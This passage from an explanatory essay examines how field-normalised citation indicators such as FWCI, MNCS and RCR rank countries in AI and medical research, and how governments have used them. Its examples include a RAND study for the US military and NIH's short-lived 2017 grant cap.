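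Ellis, by contrast, calls China the top collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union in AI research. Both findings can be right, because China has so many researchers that it can be the most frequent partner of all three and still collaborate with them less than expected for its size. We can be quite sure that the size adjustment accounts for most of this disagreement, though the findings also cover different years.

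### Medical AI, where an RCR ranking would be possible

Biomedicine is the only part of AI where the RCR covers most papers, and no published ranking of countries in that area seems to use it. The closest substitute is a ranking by ordinary citations. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* assigned 29,114 articles to countries. The averages below are calculated from its totals, except the Dutch one, which the study reports.

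| Country | Articles | Citations | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,707 | 197,032 | 20.3 |
| China | 7,410 | 73,298 | 9.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2,287 | 48,236 | 21.1 |
| Germany | 1,971 | 37,943 | 19.3 |
| South Korea | 1,761 | 24,785 | 14.1 |
| Netherlands | About 1,100 | 30,566 | 27.6 |

The United States leads on articles and citations, and the Netherlands leads on average citations per article. Slovenia (27.0), Greece (23.5), Cyprus (22.9) and Singapore (21.8) follow the Netherlands on that average. The study included countries with as few as 30 articles. A country with 30 articles and an average of 27 would have a margin of error of about 16, so it could easily come first or drop below South Korea. Under the FWCI chart's threshold of 1,000 papers, Slovenia and Cyprus would almost certainly disappear and the Netherlands would remain first.

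Normalising would correct for at least one cause of China's low average. China overtook the United States in yearly output only in 2022, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to attract citations. The RCR adjusts for a paper's age, which would remove most of this effect.

But I doubt that the adjustment would close the gap. If citations arrive at a steady rate, the average Chinese article would need to have had only half as long to collect them as the average American one for the gap to close. The United States would therefore probably stay ahead of China on the RCR, but by less than the factor of two in the table. The positions of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are harder to guess, because the RCR also adjusts for each paper's topic.

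*The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research*, a much larger study by Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller, found a similar pattern in 397,967 publications from 2000 to 2022, which had 14.5 million citations. Asia published the most, but North America and Europe contributed most of the papers in high-ranking outlets, and their research received up to 50% more citations than that of other regions. The study used outlet rankings normalised by field, which can't replace an RCR because they adjust for the standing of the journal and not for the citations of each paper.

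## How governments and funders have used these figures

Governments encounter citation figures in reports they commission, in news about other reports and, less often, in funding rules. Official documents that quote FWCI, MNCS or RCR for AI are hard to find. In the best-documented AI case, a study for the US Department of Defense counted highly cited papers rather than using any of the three indicators. The best-documented attempt to base a funding rule on one of the three was in medical research, where NIH used the RCR in 2017 to justify a limit on grants, then dropped the limit within six weeks.

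### A count of top papers for the US military

The Department of Defense asked the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for a quick way to judge where countries stand in a field of technology. Schmid, in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, tried out the method on AI and machine learning in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Schmid compared them on four separate measures:

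- the number of papers among the most cited tenth of the world's AI papers from the same year;
- the share of all possible collaborations between a country's research organisations that actually took place;
- patents, with more weight for countries whose inventors tend to file in many countries;
- the number of organisations with at least one AI paper or patent.

The United States came first on three of the four.

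Germany's figures for 2015 show how the first measure works. German researchers published 1,060 AI papers that year, and 210 of them had more than 18 citations by August 2019, which put them in the top tenth. Germany therefore scored 210. Its top-10% share would have been 19.8%, about twice the world's. A country with 300 papers, 90 of them in the top tenth, would have a higher share than Germany (30%) but a much lower score on Schmid's count (90).

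Schmid preferred the count of top papers because the quality of papers varies between countries. Earlier research had found that cash rewards for publishing seemed to have produced a glut of weak papers in China. Weak papers pull down an average such as FWCI or MNCS but don't affect a count of top papers.

FWCI would probably also have put the United States first among the nine countries in Schmid's comparison. Only three of them were in the top ten that Times Higher Education published for 2011 to 2015, and the United States was ahead of the other two, Germany and the United Kingdom. But Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong had the three highest scores on that list, and Schmid's comparison did not include them. The selection of countries therefore mattered more than the choice of indicator. The selection was reasonable because the department wanted to know about major powers and potential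 adversaries.

The cutoff of 18 citations is harder to defend, because Schmid applied it to every AI topic. Papers in learning theory get fewer citations than papers in computer vision, so a country that specialised in learning theory would have found the cutoff harder to reach.

### One score or several

Many indexes combine their measures into one composite score. Schmid decided against this because earlier studies of innovation indexes had found that the choice of weights could change the ranking considerably.

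Suppose country P scores 90 out of 100 for papers and 30 for patents, while country Q scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, P leads 60 to 57.5. If patents get 60% of the weight, Q leads 59 to 54. Both sets of weights are defensible, but neither composite score shows that P does excellent research and turns little of it into inventions.

DORA, a group best known for opposing the misuse of journal impact factors, gives a similar warning in its *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024). It objects that composite indicators add up scores for very different things using arbitrary weights.

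Reporting the measures separately also has drawbacks. If no country comes first on all of them, an analyst can't name a leader without using judgement, as Schmid concedes, and each government can quote whichever measure ranks it highest. Such selective quoting still seems a smaller problem than a composite's choice of weights, because a reader who sees all four measures can notice it, while few readers of a composite will recalculate it with different weights.

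### From citation attention to leading the race

Hook's study for Digital Science found that China received more than 40% of citation attention in AI, but some coverage claimed more than the study had found. In the announcement, Ellis called AI a "strategic asset" comparable to energy or military capability, though the main claim was about research. Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research*, written for people who follow technology policy, went further and said the research suggested China was leading the global AI race. It also reported that China's output had surpassed that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, when Hook had found it about equal.

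A country's share of citations is not enough to show that it leads in AI overall. The share grows with the number of papers, and an average such as FWCI would probably have put the United States ahead of China. Neither figure covers chips, computing power or the quality of the models that companies release.

Measures of people give different results again. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* tracks where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, work. In 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, whereas the United States had the larger share in 2022. The United States still gained more researchers from abroad than it lost, while China lost more than it gained.

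### When the indicator decides who gets the money

In Waltman and colleagues' example of the science faculty, whether the chemists or the physicists got new equipment depended on which average was used, because of the extra citations each department would bring in.

| Effect of the new equipment | Chemists get it | Physicists get it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra citations | 400 | 600 |
| Average citations per paper in the field | 5 | 10 |
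| Extra citations divided by that average | 80 | 60 |
| Faculty's ratio of averages (now 1.00) | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| Faculty's MNCS (now 1.00) | 1.40 | 1.30 |

The physicists would receive more citations, so they would win on raw counts and on the old crown indicator. But 600 citations in physics equal the total for 60 average physics papers, while 400 in chemistry equal the total for 80 average chemistry papers. MNCS and FWCI, which average papers' scores in the same way, would therefore favour the chemists.

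Waltman and colleagues think the chemists are the better investment on the information given. They admit that papers in some fields take much more time or money to produce and might deserve more weight. They advise against using the MNCS on its own.

Switching to the MNCS does not remove the problem if the fields are too broad. Suppose a ministry can fund either computer vision or learning theory, with 100 papers in each. As in the earlier example, vision papers average 24 citations worldwide and theory papers average 8. The money would raise the funded group's scores by 0.5, measured against its own topic, which means 12 more citations for each vision paper or 4 more for each theory paper.

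If the indicator treats vision and theory as separate fields, the country's MNCS for the 200 papers rises by 0.25 whichever topic the ministry funds. If it treats them as one AI field with an average of 16 citations per paper, the MNCS rises by 0.375 for vision and only 0.125 for theory. In that case, the ministry would fund vision because of how the database classifies papers.

*The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the 1990s Australia funded university research with a formula based largely on the number of papers. By 2000, a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars to a university. Australian researchers published more, but in less-cited journals. In 2010 the government introduced a more complex assessment that emphasised quality.

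A field-normalised average might have revealed the decline sooner. But a funding formula based on that average would have had the opposite fault, because a university could raise its average by not publishing its weaker papers.

### The NIH grant cap

On 2 May 2017, NIH (2017) announced that it would limit how much support one scientist could hold. Francis Collins, then its director, wrote that 10% of NIH-funded investigators received over 40% of the money, while mid-career scientists' share of awards was falling. NIH would assign each grant points based on its type, complexity and size. Scientists whose total would exceed 21 points, equivalent to three R01 grants, would have to explain how they would reduce their load. NIH expected the limit to affect about 6% of its investigators and free up about 1,600 new awards.

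Collins's main argument was that each additional grant to the same scientist produced less additional research. The announcement does not mention the RCR, but it cites an analysis by Mike Lauer, the NIH official in charge of outside grants, who had measured scientists' output by adding up the RCRs of their papers. *The data and analysis underlying NIH's decision to cap research support*, by Janssens et al. (2017), traces the 21-point threshold to an analysis of this kind.

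The evidence for diminishing returns was weaker than it looked. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, examined Lauer's graphs in Calling Bullshit's *The Rule of 21, Part 1*. The graphs plotted the output of 71,493 investigators against their grant points, with both on logarithmic scales. The curve flattened as points increased, which Lauer took as a sign of diminishing returns, but a curve on such a plot can flatten while returns are still rising.

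| Grant points | Output | Slope on the logarithmic plot since the previous row | Extra output per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | | |
| 8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.175 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.300 |

The slope falls from 3 to 2, but the extra output per point nearly doubles. Bergstrom did not claim that returns never diminish. Another critic, Shane Crotty, had redrawn the data on ordinary scales, and returns appeared to rise at first and then fall. Bergstrom had not checked that graph.

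In Calling Bullshit's *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, Bergstrom made a more basic objection. Lauer had compared scientists with different amounts of funding, but the policy would change how much funding each scientist gets. Suppose three scientists hold one, two and three grants and always produce 1, 3 and 3.5 units of research per grant, for totals of 1, 6 and 10.5. Comparing them suggests that a second grant adds 5 units and a third only 4.5, so moving a grant from the third scientist to the first should gain 0.5. But the first scientist would produce only 1 more unit and the third 3.5 fewer, a loss of 2.5. Review panels presumably give more grants to better scientists, so real data would also overstate the benefit of moving grants to scientists who have fewer.

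This objection seems to refute the calculation but not the policy. Bergstrom thought NIH could reasonably have argued for spreading its money over more approaches. Collins did make that argument, but he also made the one about returns.

NIH dropped the cap on 8 June. In *Launching the Next Generation Researchers Initiative to Strengthen the Biomedical Research Enterprise* (2017), it acknowledged "significant concerns" about the method for assessing research impact, and fears that the cap would discourage team science and complex trials. NIH planned instead to set aside about $210 million in the first year, rising to about $1.1 billion a year after five years, for early- and mid-career scientists. Grant reported in *Researchers Petition to Bring Back Grant Caps* that more than 950 researchers had signed a petition to restore the cap.

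In their critique of the RCR's algorithm, Janssens and colleagues described the RCR as central to the withdrawn policy. But Hutchins and colleagues, who had developed the indicator at NIH, said this was an oversimplification because NIH also considers public health needs, scientific opportunity and workforce stability when it funds research.

Both positions can be right. No one proposed to award grants by RCR, and Collins also cited several studies of diminishing returns by other researchers. But NIH's own analysis used the RCR to measure output, and that analysis apparently determined where the limit was set. Hutchins and colleagues did not address that narrower point.

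NIH's *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* describes current measures of success as relying heavily on publication counts and citation metrics. NIH asked for alternatives by 19 August 2026 (Neely, 2026, *NIH Issues RFI on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact*).

### Why Japan looks weak

Some results are hard to believe even when calculated correctly. When Waltman and van Eck recalculated MNCS for all of science, with authors sharing the credit for joint papers, Japan scored about the same as Iran and below China. Japan does no better on the usual alternative, the share of its papers in the world's top 10% or 1%. In *Uncertain research country rankings*, Rodríguez-Navarro (2025) objects that such measures commonly class Japan with developing countries despite its prominent scientific standing.

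Rodríguez-Navarro examined how citations were distributed in selected countries and research topics, and at universities in the Leiden Ranking. Top-10% shares are a good guide to a country's capacity for breakthroughs if its citations follow the usual lognormal curve. But some technologically advanced countries have far more little-cited papers than the curve predicts, which lowers their shares without affecting the quality of their best work. Research-intensive universities have fewer little-cited papers than predicted, so their shares overstate their capacity for breakthroughs.

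Suppose a country publishes 10,000 papers, with 1,200 in the world's top tenth and an MNCS of 1.0. Its companies then publish another 5,000 papers on small technical improvements, which average 0.1 and include none in the top tenth. The country still has 1,200 top papers, but its top-10% share falls from 12% to 8% and its MNCS from 1.0 to 0.7. FWCI would fall in the same way, so switching to one of the three indicators would not improve Japan's standing.

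The arithmetic is sound, and Rodríguez-Navarro describes the findings as self-evident mathematical facts. But the conclusion about Japan also depends on the premise that the country's scientific standing is as high as its reputation. Reputations can be out of date, and the study's results do not show how much of Japan's low score comes from little-cited papers and how much from a real decline. The study is not specifically about AI, but the same pattern could arise in AI research in any country whose companies publish many minor papers on applications.

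Counts of top papers avoid this error, which also supports Schmid's choice. But they favour large countries, so an analyst should publish both the count and the share.

### What the guidance recommends

The Leiden Manifesto, by Hicks and colleagues, lists ten principles for research evaluation. It requires normalised indicators but describes percentiles as the most robust kind, because one highly cited paper can greatly raise an average, as it did at Göttingen. Waltman is one of the manifesto's five authors, so he has endorsed an alternative to the MNCS, which he helped develop. However, the Japan study shows that one percentile indicator, the top-10% share, has its own weakness.

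Hicks and colleagues write that computer scientists need conference papers to count. The MNCS in the Leiden Ranking leaves out conference papers, so it is a poor basis for AI policy. Hicks and colleagues also recommend publishing indicators with error bars where possible and with no more than one decimal place.

DORA also recommends a single decimal place for FWCI. Rounding the Times Higher Education scores in this way changes how the list reads:

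| Rounded FWCI, 2011–2015 | Countries and regions |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | Switzerland |
| 2.2 | Singapore |
| 2.0 | Hong Kong |
| 1.8 | United States |
| 1.7 | Italy, Netherlands, Australia, Germany |
| 1.6 | Belgium, United Kingdom |

The top four countries keep their places, while the other six form two groups. An Italian minister could no longer claim that Italy ranks above Germany.

DORA advises using FWCI only for large sets of papers, typically thousands, and never for individual researchers. Switzerland's 1,685 AI papers over five years barely meet the size standard, and a single year's output would not. DORA has similar concerns about the RCR.

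These indicators are easily confused. DORA's guidance, for example, wrongly describes FWCI as a set's average citations divided by the average expected number, which is the old ratio of averages. Elsevier instead calculates FWCI by averaging the scores of the individual papers.

### The case for using the indicators anyway

Policymakers need evidence to justify how they spend public money. In *Citation Metrics: A Philosophy of Science Perspective*, Lisciandra (2025) sets out their case for using citation metrics. The metrics are quick to use, their criteria are clear and open to everyone, and analysts can correct many of their biases, whereas individual assessors may be more partial. A country that gave up metrics while others kept them might also do worse in international rankings and competitions for funding.

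The time saved is a strong argument for using citation metrics at the scale of a country. If two experts each spent half an hour on every American AI paper from 2011 to 2015, they would need about 25,500 hours in total, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. An analyst with access to SciVal can get the FWCI of the same papers in minutes. The experts might also disagree, since correlations between reviewers in the NIH exercises were low.

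Normalised scores are also fairer than raw counts to countries whose researchers work in little-cited fields. Lisciandra objects that specialists still have no agreed way to adjust for field, so metrics favour some fields and hold others back. This criticism applies most strongly to the journal impact factor, Lisciandra's main example, which does not adjust for field. FWCI, MNCS and RCR do, but the vision and theory example shows that a poor choice of field can still misdirect funding.

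Hicks and colleagues see a role for both figures and expert panels, since figures can help counter a panel's prejudices and a panel can notice when a figure is misleading. Using both seems right for assessing countries too. An FWCI is a cheap way to identify where a country might be strong or weak, and experts can then read a sample of the papers before anyone reallocates funding.

### Questions to ask when someone says a country leads

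- Does "leads" refer to the number of papers, all citations, the average paper or the most cited papers?
- How did the analysts decide which papers were about AI, and did they include conference papers?
- Which countries did they leave out, and how many papers did a country need to qualify?
- Which papers does the indicator compare each AI paper with, and does 1.0 mean the world average or the typical NIH-funded paper?
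- Did every country on a joint paper get full credit?
- Would the order survive rounding to one decimal place, or removing the latest year and the three most cited papers?
- If money depends on the answer, does the figure show what would happen if the money moved?
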